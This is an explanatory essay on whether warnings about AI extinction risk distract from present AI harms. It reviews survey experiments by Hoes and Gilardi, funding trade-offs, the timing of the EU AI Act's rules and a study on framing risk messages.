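Some critics think that asking which danger is larger is itself harmful, because talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

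Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of this claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each participant outside the control group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

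Contrary to the critics' view, reading the existential headlines mostly did not make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI's ability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale, and its ability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

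One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which existential headlines lowered the rating for how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and so deserves more weight. But participants in the third experiment rated every kind of risk, while those in the second rated one statement of each type they were given. The longer list in the third experiment may have reminded participants of immediate harms.

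The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments showed people only five headlines and did not follow them through months of news coverage.

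The experiments also measured public concern rather than funding or lawmaking, where distraction would do more damage. People can worry about two risks at once, but $10 million that a foundation spends on alignment research can't also fund audits of hiring software. That spending reduces funding for the audits only if the money would otherwise have gone to them. For example, when Anthropic expanded its safety work in November 2026, dozens of the engineers it moved had been improving its models' capabilities, so moving them did not take staff away from research on present harms.

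*Big bang, low bar* notes that fear of extinction came up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament before the United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Politicians therefore spent some time on existential risk, but this does not show that they would otherwise have spent that time on bias or job losses.

The European Union's AI Act is a more concrete test because it covers both kinds of harm. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include duties to manage the gravest risks, took effect in August 2025. PPC Land reports that its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, have been delayed to 2027. The delayed rules are the ones closest to everyday harms, as a critic could fairly point out. But the timing alone does not show that fear of extinction contributed to the delay, because companies that use such systems had their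 own reasons to want one.

To establish that, researchers would have to compare what funders and legislatures did about present harms with what they would have done if nobody had warned of extinction. Neither the experiments nor a list of laws can provide that comparison.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Reactions to messages are weaker evidence than votes or donations, but if the finding holds, campaigners who fear extinction may win more support for laws against misaligned AI by starting with the present harms that critics accuse them of ignoring.
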